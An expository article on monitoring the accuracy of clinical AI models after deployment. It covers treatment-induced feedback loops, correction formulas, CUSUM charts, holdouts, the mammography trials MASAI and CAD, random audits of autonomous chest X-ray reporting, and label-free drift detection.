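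Retraining can make the problem worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The hospital's model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO, more of them die, and a model retrained on the new records predicts 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital won't find out, because its records contain no recent transplant patients who received it. This closely resembles the problem of selective labels.

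Coma may be the clearest case in practice. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, describe how doctors predict a poor outcome, withdraw life support because of that prediction, and so bring about the patient's death. Some of these patients would have died anyway, so the prediction changed only how they died, a distinction that *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* draws. Others might have woken, but the records show the same outcome for both groups, so doctors can't use the records to learn how often the prediction is wrong.

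### Correcting the figures for treatment

Ansari and colleagues derive a correction for models that prompt treatment, which recovers the true accuracy from the distorted records. Let D denote deterioration, A an alert, and P₀ the probability of an event had the model not been used. The overall deterioration rate has two parts, one from flagged patients and one from the rest.

With the model: P(D) = P(D|A)P(A) + P(D|no A)P(no A)

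Without the model: P₀(D) = P₀(D|A)P(A) + P₀(D|no A)P(no A)

If the model changes care only through its alerts, the last terms are equal. Subtracting the second line from the first removes them:

P(D) − P₀(D) = [P(D|A) − P₀(D|A)] × P(A)

The left side is the model's effect on the overall deterioration rate, which Ansari and colleagues call the causal effect, CE. Rearranging gives the true positive predictive value:

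P₀(D|A) = P(D|A) − CE/P(A)

In the worked example, the observed value P(D|A) is 0.20 and the alert rate P(A) is 0.10. The model cut deteriorations from 60 to 40 per 1,000 patients, so CE is −0.02. The corrected value is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, which matches the true value in the example. Sensitivity can be corrected in the same way, as 1 − (rate of missed cases)/(P(D) − CE), which here is 1 − 0.02/0.06, or 67%.

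The simplest way to estimate CE is to assume that, without the model, patients would still deteriorate at the rate they did before launch. That assumption fails whenever the patients or their care change. If sicker patients raised the true rate from 60 to 70 per 1,000, and all the extra cases were among flagged patients, the true positive predictive value would be 50%, but the hospital would still calculate 40%.

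Ansari and colleagues therefore estimate CE from the treatment itself:

CE = (average effect of treatment × share of patients treated) after launch − (the same product) before launch

If treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points, and doctors treated 5% of patients before launch and treat 15% now, then CE is −0.20 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.05 = −0.02. Patients who would have been treated anyway cancel out, so the correction works for existing treatments as well as new ones. If another new test also prompts treatment, the hospital has to use the pre-launch deterioration rate for unflagged patients, because their current rate no longer shows what would have happened without the model.

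The treatment effect is the hard part to estimate, because doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest, partly for reasons that never reach the record, and this makes the treatment look weaker than it is. If the hospital estimated a 10-point benefit instead of the true 20, it would get a CE of −0.01 and a positive predictive value of 30%, which is still closer to the truth than the uncorrected 20%. The error in the corrected predictive value equals the error in the treatment effect multiplied by the number of extra treatments per alert. Here it was 10 points, with one extra treatment per alert, and it would be 3 points with 30 extra treatments per 100 alerts. Where a treatment is already at capacity, as with beds in a full intensive care unit, the model can change who gets it but not how many do, so the error is close to zero.

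Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians. The clinicians followed the alerts more and more closely while the model's true accuracy stayed constant. When the treatment rate had risen by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the observed positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, which ranged from a new treatment to one that another new test also prompted.

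These results confirm the algebra more than they show that the method would work in a hospital. The simulation included patient characteristics that only clinicians could see, but those characteristics did not affect whom the clinicians treated, so there was no hidden selection to bias the estimate of the treatment effect. The method also handles only one yes-or-no prediction per patient, whereas TREWS and Epic's model update their scores throughout a stay. Ansari and colleagues leave repeated predictions to later work.

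### Charting untreated patients

A hospital can avoid estimating the treatment effect by looking only at patients who got no extra treatment, since their outcomes are unaltered. But these patients are mostly low-risk, and the group becomes even lower-risk as doctors come to trust the model and treat more of the patients it flags. The group's average outcome then shifts even if the model has not gotten worse, and a chart of that average raises false alarms.

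Feng and colleagues solve this by comparing like with like. They ask whether untreated patients with a given predicted risk deteriorate as often as such patients used to. Their chart is a version of the CUSUM chart. In the simplest case, each untreated patient contributes

(outcome − expected risk) × predicted score,

where the outcome is 1 for deterioration and 0 otherwise. The expected risk comes only from earlier patients. The chart takes the largest total, positive or negative, over all possible starting points, because nobody knows when a change began. To set the alarm limit, a computer repeatedly simulates outcomes for the same patients on the assumption that nothing has changed. The operator chooses the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, and Feng and colleagues mostly used 10%. With too few baseline patients the true chance is higher.

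The method is valid under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same score and recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to how the patient would have fared untreated. Hospital doctors often violate this assumption because they notice things that are not in the record. The second assumption allows for this, as long as its effect stays constant over time. Suppose patients with a 30% risk deteriorate only 20% of the time when untreated, because doctors have treated the sicker ones. If that 10-point gap stays the same, it cancels out when the hospital compares this month with last month, so a rise from 20% to 25% reflects a real change.

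The gap may change if doctors begin to doubt the model and rely more on their own judgement. In the worst case that Feng and colleagues simulated, doctors changed their behaviour just as the model's accuracy changed, and the chart's power to detect the change fell by 30%. The researchers consider this timing unlikely, since doctors would have to know at once that the model had gone wrong.

Trust in the model is a bigger difficulty, because doctors who trust it treat more of the flagged patients and leave fewer untreated ones to measure. Suppose the model in the 1,000-patient example decays, so that only 30 of every 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment instead of 40. The hospital would need 9 × 0.4 × 0.6/0.1² = 216 untreated flagged patients for the shortfall to reach three standard deviations. If doctors treat half of the flagged patients, the hospital has 216 untreated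 ones after about 4,300 patients in all. If they treat 95%, it needs about 43,000. If they treat every flagged patient, this method can never detect the decay.

In simulations by Feng and colleagues, more trust greatly lengthened detection delay when the change was concentrated in high-risk patients. It made little difference when low-risk and high-risk patients changed equally, because the change also appeared in untreated low-risk patients. Ansari and colleagues cite this work as showing that the chart becomes less effective as trust increases, which is true only in the first case. That case matters most to a hospital because its warnings are meant for high-risk patients.

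Feng and colleagues also tried the chart on the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They began monitoring in mid-December 2019. The chart started to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. Two changes may have caused the alarm. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The alarm came more than half a year after the first sign of a change, even though outcomes were known soon after each operation and the chart had a 20% allowance for false alarms.

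A hospital also has to decide which measure of accuracy to track. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that doctors can book follow-up appointments for those at risk. They compared tracking average predictive values, tracking predictive values within chosen subgroups, and checking whether predictions were overconfident in any subgroup. Checking for overconfidence detected decay most reliably, though staff may find the result harder to interpret than a fall in positive predictive value. It can also raise an alarm about a small group for whom the model was never accurate.

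One chart in the simulation ignored the effect of treatment. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when accuracy fell for every patient, but only because the predictive value had already dropped when the model went live. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. A hospital couldn't tell from such an alarm whether the model had become less accurate or its doctors had prevented the outcomes the model predicted.

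### Withholding the output at random

A *holdout* avoids most of these assumptions. The model scores every patient, but the hospital hides the output for a randomly chosen group, whom doctors treat on their own judgement. In the worked example, a holdout of 100 patients would contain about 10 whom the model would have flagged, and about four of those would deteriorate, which directly gives the true positive predictive value of 40%. Comparing the whole holdout with everyone else also gives the model's effect on outcomes, since 6% of the holdout deteriorate against 4% of the others. This effect is the CE, which Ansari and colleagues otherwise have to estimate from a model of the treatment.

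Ten flagged patients are too few to rely on. To estimate the predictive value to within 10 percentage points, the hospital needs about 92 flagged patients, which requires a holdout of about 920. Around 18 of those 920 would deteriorate but would have stayed well if doctors had seen the warnings. Ansari and colleagues object to holdouts for this reason. Once clinicians have built a tool into their work and it has become the standard of care, withholding it may put patients at risk or unfairly give them less attention.

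The objection to a holdout assumes that the tool helps, which often hasn't been established. In the radiotherapy example, the patients in a holdout would have kept their treatment and lived longer. A small, temporary holdout is therefore easiest to justify at launch, when the benefit is uncertain and many patients are still waiting for the system anyway. A hospital could set the number of patients in advance, stop when it reaches that number, and repeat the holdout only after a major change to the model, the treatment or the patients. A holdout is much harder to justify when there is good evidence that the tool saves lives. Exempting the highest-risk patients would reduce the potential harm, but the hospital would then learn nothing about the group already least represented in untreated patients' charts. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that passive monitoring may not be enough when a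 change is likely to affect patients whom doctors nearly always treat, and they suggest hiding the recommendations at random where this is ethical.

Randomisation doesn't always speed up detection. In the readmission study, Feng and colleagues also randomised the treatment itself, which is more intrusive than hiding a prediction because the doctor no longer makes the decision. This helped when the model became less accurate for patients who got a follow-up appointment. It slowed detection when the model became less accurate for patients who got none, because doctors sent more patients home without an appointment than randomisation did, which produced more data about them. Feng and colleagues judged it reasonable to monitor this model using ordinary records and a chart for overconfident predictions.

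Hiding the output patient by patient can make the model's effect look smaller, because a doctor who sees the alerts for some patients may learn from them and treat the others differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial instead, in which some caregivers get the model and others don't, and the hospital compares their patients' outcomes. This avoids much of the problem and tests directly whether patients are better off with the model. But Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can take years. By the time the results come out, the patients, the treatments or the model may have changed.

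## AI in breast screening and chest X-ray reading

A breast screening programme may need two or three years to learn that its readers missed a cancer, whereas a hospital usually knows within days whether a patient developed sepsis. If the readers see something suspicious on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, they recall the woman for more tests, and a biopsy usually shows within weeks whether she has cancer. If they see nothing suspicious, she has no further tests, and a tumour they missed stays unknown until she feels a lump or a later mammogram shows it.

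### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next scheduled one. Interval cancers make up 28% to 33% of the breast cancers in women who attend screening, according to *Benefits and harms of mammography screening*, and they tend to be more aggressive than other breast cancers. Sweden invites women for screening every 18 months to two years, and Britain every three years. A full count of interval cancers takes at least that long, plus some months for the cancer registries to receive the reports.

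For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran a Google AI system on the old mammograms of 115,973 British women and checked the women's records for the following 39 months. Doctors had found 876 cancers at the original screening, 336 between rounds and 789 at the next round. The system flagged 91% of the cancers found at the original screening, but only 54% of all 2,001. Testing it against the original screening results alone would have given the 91% figure and left out the cancers found later.

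The late labels are also noisy, because many interval cancers don't result from a reading error. When radiologists re-examine the earlier mammogram, they find that the first readers overlooked something in about a third of cases. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) found this in 37 of 119 cases in a Swiss programme. In the other 82, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer even in hindsight. If a third of interval cancers are misses, a system that doubles the number of misses raises the interval cancer rate by only a third.

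### Computer-aided detection

American radiologists adopted an earlier kind of cancer-finding software, computer-aided detection (CAD), long before anyone knew whether it helped. CAD marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether they matter. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

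The first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in everyday practice, published in April 2007 by Fenton, Taplin, Carney and others, covered 222,135 women at 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities began using CAD during that time. With CAD, facilities recalled 32% more women and performed biopsies on 20% more, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). But they found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before installing CAD and 4.20 after. The researchers estimated that for each additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, 156 women had an unnecessary recall and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy.

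Use of CAD kept growing, and by 2012 it was part of 83% of screening mammograms in a group of American registries, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). The study compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

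Both studies were observational, so facilities with CAD may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Lehman and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD. The radiologists' sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. They may have relied on the software and paid less attention to spots it did not mark, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution because the result comes from a subgroup.

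Label delay explains little of the 17 years between approval and the second study. Both research teams counted cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, so a large comparison could have been ready early in the 2000s. Approval was based on laboratory tests with selected mammograms, and Medicare paid for CAD without asking for results from clinical practice. An early signal was also available, because a facility knows its recalls and biopsies within weeks and its detection rate within months. A large rise in recalls with no rise in cancers found is a reason to investigate.

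### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers tested modern AI much more carefully in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots on those that scored 8 or more. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the others.

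The researchers published the results in three stages:

| Published | Measure | With AI | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | Cancers found per 1,000, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| February 2025 | Cancers found per 1,000, all women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| February 2025 | Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| February 2025 | Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| January 2026 | Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |

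The first stage was a safety check. The researchers had decided in advance that the detection rate in the AI group had to be above 3 per 1,000. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was about twice that, so they did not halt the trial. For the second stage, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers found, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765).

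The main result came almost five years after the first woman joined. The last women had their mammograms in December 2022 and were followed for two years, until December 2024. The researchers then allowed another six months for cancer registries to update their records. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group.

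They had set out to show that AI support was not much worse, meaning that it did not raise the interval cancer rate by 20% or more. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88. Its 95% interval follows from the two counts:

ln(0.88) ± 1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)

which gives a ratio between 0.65 and 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial met its goal, but narrowly. By the same formula, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have pushed the upper end past 1.20. Two equal groups with 93 each would have given an upper end of 1.33. Even with 106,000 women, the trial could rule out a 20% rise only because the AI group did somewhat better than the other. It was too small to show that AI reduces interval cancers, as Gommers and colleagues acknowledge in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

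### Judging an early measure by the late one

Screening programmes that adopt AI mostly have only early measures, such as detection and recall, by which to judge it. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study of 463,094 women, measured detection and recall. Screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

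A higher detection rate is encouraging, but it has misled screening programmes before. Farber, Houssami and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography*, studied 2.7 million screenings in New South Wales, Australia, where the programme replaced film with digital images around 2009. The rise in detection was nearly as large as in MASAI, yet interval cancers also rose:

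| Change | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | Interval cancers, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film to digital, New South Wales | 4.86 to 6.11 (up 26%) | 2.56 to 2.84 (up 11%) |
| Standard reading to AI support, MASAI | 5.0 to 6.4 (up 29%) | 1.76 to 1.55 (down 12%) |

Detection can rise without a fall in interval cancers if the extra tumours grow slowly. The next mammogram would have caught some of them in time. Others would never have caused symptoms, and finding them raises the detection rate even though the women who have them go through surgery or radiotherapy they didn't need.

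Sensitivity has the same weakness, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. In New South Wales it rose from 65.5% to 68.2%, although more women had interval cancers. In MASAI it rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Even with the standard group's 93 interval cancers, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the improvement comes from the extra detections, which the researchers had published a year earlier.

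The type of cancer found is a better guide. Luminal A is a common, usually slow-growing kind of invasive breast cancer. The other invasive types have a worse outlook and more often appear between screenings. Subtracting the published counts from one another gives this breakdown of the MASAI results:

| | Found at screening: AI | Found at screening: standard | Interval cancers: AI | Interval cancers: standard |
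| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In situ (not yet invasive) | 68 | 45 | 7 | 4 |
| Invasive, luminal A or unclassified | 172 | 140 | 32 | 30 |
| Invasive, other types | 98 | 77 | 43 | 59 |
| All | 338 | 262 | 82 | 93 |

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The whole fall was in the more aggressive types, where screening found 21 more cancers and there were 16 fewer interval cancers (43 against 59). Interval cancers of the other types did not fall, although screening found 55 more cancers of those types. Hernström and colleagues had suggested in February 2025 that finding more small, aggressive cancers could reduce interval cancers later, and the result went in that direction. But the numbers are small, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as 43 against 59 about one time in nine.

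The two older cases fit the same pattern. Lehman and colleagues found that radiologists using CAD detected more in situ cancers (1.2 per 1,000 against 0.9) but no more invasive ones. In New South Wales, Farber and colleagues adjusted for existing trends and estimated that the switch from film to digital raised in situ detection by 0.28 per 1,000 and lowered invasive detection by 0.21, while interval cancers jumped by 0.75 and then gradually declined. The unadjusted figures would have hidden the drop in invasive detection, because the rate rose from 4.08 to 4.79 per 1,000 between the film and digital periods. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a programme that finds more cancers should at least check whether the extra ones are dangerous.

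A software update can also look better than it is when judged only on early labels, which leave out interval cancers, the ones diagnosed after a screening that found nothing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% with the older version.

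### Recall rate as an alarm

The share of women a system would recall is known as soon as it has read their mammograms. This recall rate can't prove that the system finds the right cancers, but a sudden change in the rate can reveal a fault years before any interval cancer does.

A Scottish research team found such a fault when it ran a commercial AI tool called Mia on three years of mammograms from the Grampian region. Between 2016 and 2019, technicians had upgraded the software on four of the region's mammography machines, at different times. The tool would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women in any month before the upgrades, and between 24% and 39% afterwards. Nobody had changed the AI, and the human first readers' recall rate stayed about the same. The jump at each machine coincided with its upgrade, so the researchers could trace the cause from the image files. They then set separate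 thresholds for the old and new software.

No woman was affected, because the tool was running on old images. In live use, even a rise from 13.2% (the highest month before the upgrades) to 23.8% (the lowest month after them) would have shown up within about 100 mammograms, by the 9p/d² rule of thumb. The interval cancers among the same women would have taken three years to appear.

Kelly and colleagues used recall rate in this way during a silent run. From November 2023 to February 2024, Google's system read new mammograms at 12 London sites. The researchers had set its thresholds on mammograms from around 2016, and they wanted it to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader. After about two weeks they checked:

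| | First two weeks: AI | First two weeks: first reader | After the change: AI | After the change: first reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

Raising the thresholds brought the first service to its target but left the second well above it. The system ranked the new mammograms as well as the old ones, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both, so the problem was mainly where the researchers had set the thresholds. Newer machines were one likely cause. The detection rate would have been little use over so short a time because the whole test included only 73 women with cancer. Kelly and colleagues also warn that both human and AI results varied a lot from week to week, which makes a slow drift hard to see.

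Recall rate is a poor alarm for a system that quietly starts to miss cancers. Most women whom radiologists recall don't have cancer, so the missed ones barely change the total. Suppose that the AI-supported programme in MASAI began to miss a fifth of the cancers it had been finding, while false alarms stayed the same. Recalls would fall only from 2.09% to 1.97%. The 9p/d² rule gives the number of women each measure would need, and MASAI's pace of about 5,350 women a month turns that into time:

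| Measure | Women needed | Months of screening | Label delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall rate | 116,000 | 22 | Days |
| Cancers found at screening | 35,000 | 7 | Weeks |
| Interval cancers, if every missed cancer becomes one | 8,600 | 2 | About 2½ years |
| Interval cancers, if one in seven does | 420,000 | 79 | About 2½ years |

The last row assumes the ratio seen in MASAI, where there were 76 extra detections and 11 fewer interval cancers. If that ratio holds, interval cancers are the latest and weakest signal of this fault, and the detection rate is the best warning. A programme should therefore chart both recall and detection. A fall in detection is a good reason to stop and investigate, although a rise doesn't show that women are better off.

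*Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes testing two versions of an AI product on the mammogram sets that the British health service uses to assess its human readers. The correct answers for these sets are already known, so a hospital could test an update on them before installing it, without needing new patients. This would not have caught the Scottish fault, because the test images stay the same when a hospital upgrades its imaging machines.

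### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

In every breast screening design above, a radiologist still looks at the images. Some radiologists in Britain have proposed going further with chest X-rays, which make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging. An AI system would sort them into normal and abnormal, and issue reports on the normal ones without a human checking them. The proposal is attractive because Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is currently illegal in the UK because radiation rules require a human to sign off each report. The Lithuanian company Oxipit already has European clearance for such a product.

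Hospitals normally find reporting errors through discrepancy audits, in which radiologists compare a report with a colleague's reading or with later findings. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals can no longer use these audits once radiologists stop reporting the X-rays. Without a written report, software can't extract a label either. Staff can still file an incident report when they learn of an error, but Nash and colleagues expect them to file too few to rely on, as is usual with medical devices.

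Feedback would be weaker for chest X-rays than for breast screening, where the programme invites women back. Many chest X-ray patients have no follow-up appointment. If the system misses a lung tumour, the patient may return with symptoms a year later, perhaps to a different hospital, and someone would have to connect the diagnosis to the old X-ray to discover the error.

Studies report sensitivities above 99% for systems tuned to report normal X-rays automatically, meaning that they flag more than 99% of abnormal X-rays. Patients care about a different figure, the share of "normal" reports that are wrong, which can exceed 1%. If 400 of 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, a system with 99% sensitivity calls four of them normal. To reach that sensitivity, it must also send many normal X-rays to a radiologist, and the systems studied recognised only 28% to 67% of normal X-rays as normal. If it recognises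 half, it issues 304 normal reports, of which four, or 1.3%, are wrong. Many such errors would be harmless, and radiologists have no agreed definition of "normal". A missed tumour would count the same as a missed old scar unless the hospital decided beforehand which findings matter.

### Random audits

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays the AI classified as normal. This is a *random audit*, an expert review of randomly chosen decisions, whether or not anyone complained. It provides a label within days, when otherwise one might take a year to arrive or never arrive.

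The number of re-readings depends on how rare the misses are. If a share p of the normal reports are wrong, the chance that n re-readings include at least one miss is

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, a radiologist needs to re-read n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) X-rays, where p is the miss rate. When misses are rare, n is close to 3/p. For a miss rate of 0.5%, n is about 600, which would take 12 weeks at 50 X-rays a week.

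| Share of normal reports that are wrong | Re-readings for a 95% chance of at least one miss | Weeks at 50 a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 149 | 3 |
| 1% | 299 | 6 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 |

The formula doesn't include the hospital's size, so a hospital that issues 1,000 automatic reports a week needs the same 600 re-readings as one that issues 100, but it sends out far more wrong reports while it waits. At a miss rate of 0.5%, it would send out 60 in the 12 weeks, and the audit would find about three of them. The other patients would benefit only if the hospital used those three to work out what the system overlooks and searched its records for similar X-rays.

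If 600 re-readings turn up no misses, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.5%. If they turn up one miss, the rate could be as high as about 0.9%. Detecting a doubling of the rate from 0.5% to 1% takes 1,800 re-readings under the 9p/d² rule, or 36 weeks at 50 a week. Pooling the audits of twenty hospitals would cut that to less than two weeks, but if only one hospital had a fault, results from the other nineteen would dilute the evidence of it.

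These figures hold only if the reviewer catches every miss. A radiologist who catches four in five would need about 750 re-readings instead of 600. Reviewers may also be less alert if they know the AI has already classified an X-ray as normal, so it makes sense to mix audit cases into their ordinary work. Nash and colleagues recommend giving radiologists some normal X-rays anyway, because people who see only abnormal ones may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees need the practice.

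A hospital can find misses with fewer re-readings by sampling more heavily from reports with scores near the threshold. Suppose half of all misses are among the 10% of normal reports with scores closest to the threshold. The miss rate in that group is then 2.5%, and 119 re-readings give a 95% chance of finding at least one miss. But the system may also miss a kind of disease it never learned to recognise, and those cases would have scores far from the threshold. Part of the audit therefore still has to sample at random from all the reports.

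Random audits work less well in breast screening, where visible misses are much rarer. MASAI's AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women. If about a third of those were visible on the earlier mammogram, a second reader would find one in roughly every 2,000 mammograms, and would need to re-read about 6,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Fewer would probably be enough, because re-reading would also find some cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected until the next screening round. But an audit of 50 mammograms a week could still take as long as waiting for the interval cancers to appear.

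## Hospital monitors that do not wait for outcomes

Audits take up radiologists' time, and outcomes can take years to arrive. Some monitors need neither. They use only the patient data that go into a model and the predictions that come out, which a hospital has straight away. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested one such monitor on the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals.

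The model in the study predicts whether a patient on a general medical ward will die in hospital within two weeks. It uses 91 items from the patient's record, such as laboratory results and transfusions, and makes a new prediction every 24 hours. No doctor acted on its predictions. The researchers trained it on records from 2010 to 2018, then replayed the records from March 2019 to August 2020 day by day, as if the model were in use.

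### What the Toronto monitor detected

The monitor compares the model's risk scores for recent patients with its scores for earlier ones, without using any information about who died. The comparison is a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which rests on how similar pairs of patients' scores are:

MMD² = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

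If nothing has changed, two patients from different groups are about as similar as two from the same group, and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.80 and 0.78 within the groups but 0.70 between them, the result is 0.18. A computer can shuffle the patients between the groups many times to see how often chance alone gives a value that large.

Subasri and colleagues first used the test to compare groups of patients who differed in a known way. They then ran it on a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time.

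| Change | Shift detected? |
| --- | --- |
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and larger for younger groups |
| Men or women only | No |
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Two hospitals adopt a more sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) | No |
| One hospital orders fewer BNP tests (for heart failure) | Yes |
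| The same hospital orders fewer D-dimer tests (for blood clots) | Yes |
| The pandemic period as a whole | No |
| April 2020, the first lockdown | Yes |

The last two rows show that pooling several months of data hid a change that was visible over two weeks.

The blood-test rows are the most useful to a hospital, because people are unlikely to think of ordering fewer tests as a change to an AI system. But the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after these changes, and by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the drop in BNP tests. The new troponin test caused no detectable shift, perhaps because the model's scores depended little on it.

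Subasri and colleagues also tried retraining the model whenever the monitor raised an alarm, which worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. They report that during the pandemic, the retrained model's AUROC was 0.44 higher than that of a model left unchanged. This figure is hard to believe, though retraining probably helped by a much smaller amount. In the main groups of diagnoses, the model's AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.87. Even if the retrained model reached 0.87, the unchanged one would have had to fall to 0.43, which is worse than random scores. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best retraining settings using the same 18 months of data they used to report the results.

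The monitor can raise an alarm without labels, but retraining the model requires them. The best version learned from the previous 60 days of records, which was possible because deaths within two weeks are known within two weeks. In breast screening, a similar monitor could raise an alarm within days, but the hospital would still have to wait years for interval cancers to appear before it could fully retrain the model.

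### Working back from flags to disease

An alarm of this kind shows that the scores have changed but not what the change means. A related method, black box shift estimation, turns a change in a model's outputs into an estimate of how many patients have the disease. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with a disease (its sensitivity) and 10% of patients without it (its false-positive rate). If π is the prevalence, the share of all patients who have the disease, then

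share flagged = 0.8π + 0.1(1 − π).

At a prevalence of 10%, the model flags 17% of patients. If the share rises to 24%, the hospital can solve for the new prevalence:

π = (share flagged − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate) = (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

So the disease has become twice as common. With 1,000 patients, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 24%. With a weaker model that has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 30%, the interval would be nearly four times as wide because the divisor is smaller.

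All this assumes that only the prevalence has changed, and that the data for patients with the disease, and for those without it, look the same as before. That is reasonable in a flu season. But if a new laboratory machine raised the model's false-positive rate from 10% to about 18% while prevalence stayed at 10%, the model would flag 24% of patients, the same share as in the flu season. The positive predictive value would rise from 47% to 67% in the flu season but fall to 33% with the new machine. The surge in sepsis alerts in spring 2020 was ambiguous in the same way.

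### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

If a model gives probabilities, and those probabilities are calibrated, a hospital can estimate the model's accuracy before it knows any outcomes. Suppose five patients have predicted probabilities of disease of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model calls anything above 0.5 positive. The positive call for the first patient has a 90% chance of being right. The negative call for the fourth has a 70% chance, because that patient has a 30% chance of disease. The expected accuracy is

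(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9)/5 = 0.78, or 78%.

The same probabilities can be used to estimate other measures, such as sensitivity. They add up to 2.7 expected cases among the five patients, with 2.3 of those among the three patients the model classifies as positive, so the estimated sensitivity is 2.3/2.7, or 85%. If the ward starts to admit patients who are harder to classify, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the expected accuracy drops to 66%, and the hospital can see this on the day they arrive.

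The estimate can be wrong because it relies on the model's own confidence. If the last two patients in the original group really have risks of 0.5 and 0.3, the true expected accuracy is 70%, but the hospital still calculates 78%. Such errors are common over long periods. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models continued to rank patients well, but their probabilities drifted away from the real rates.

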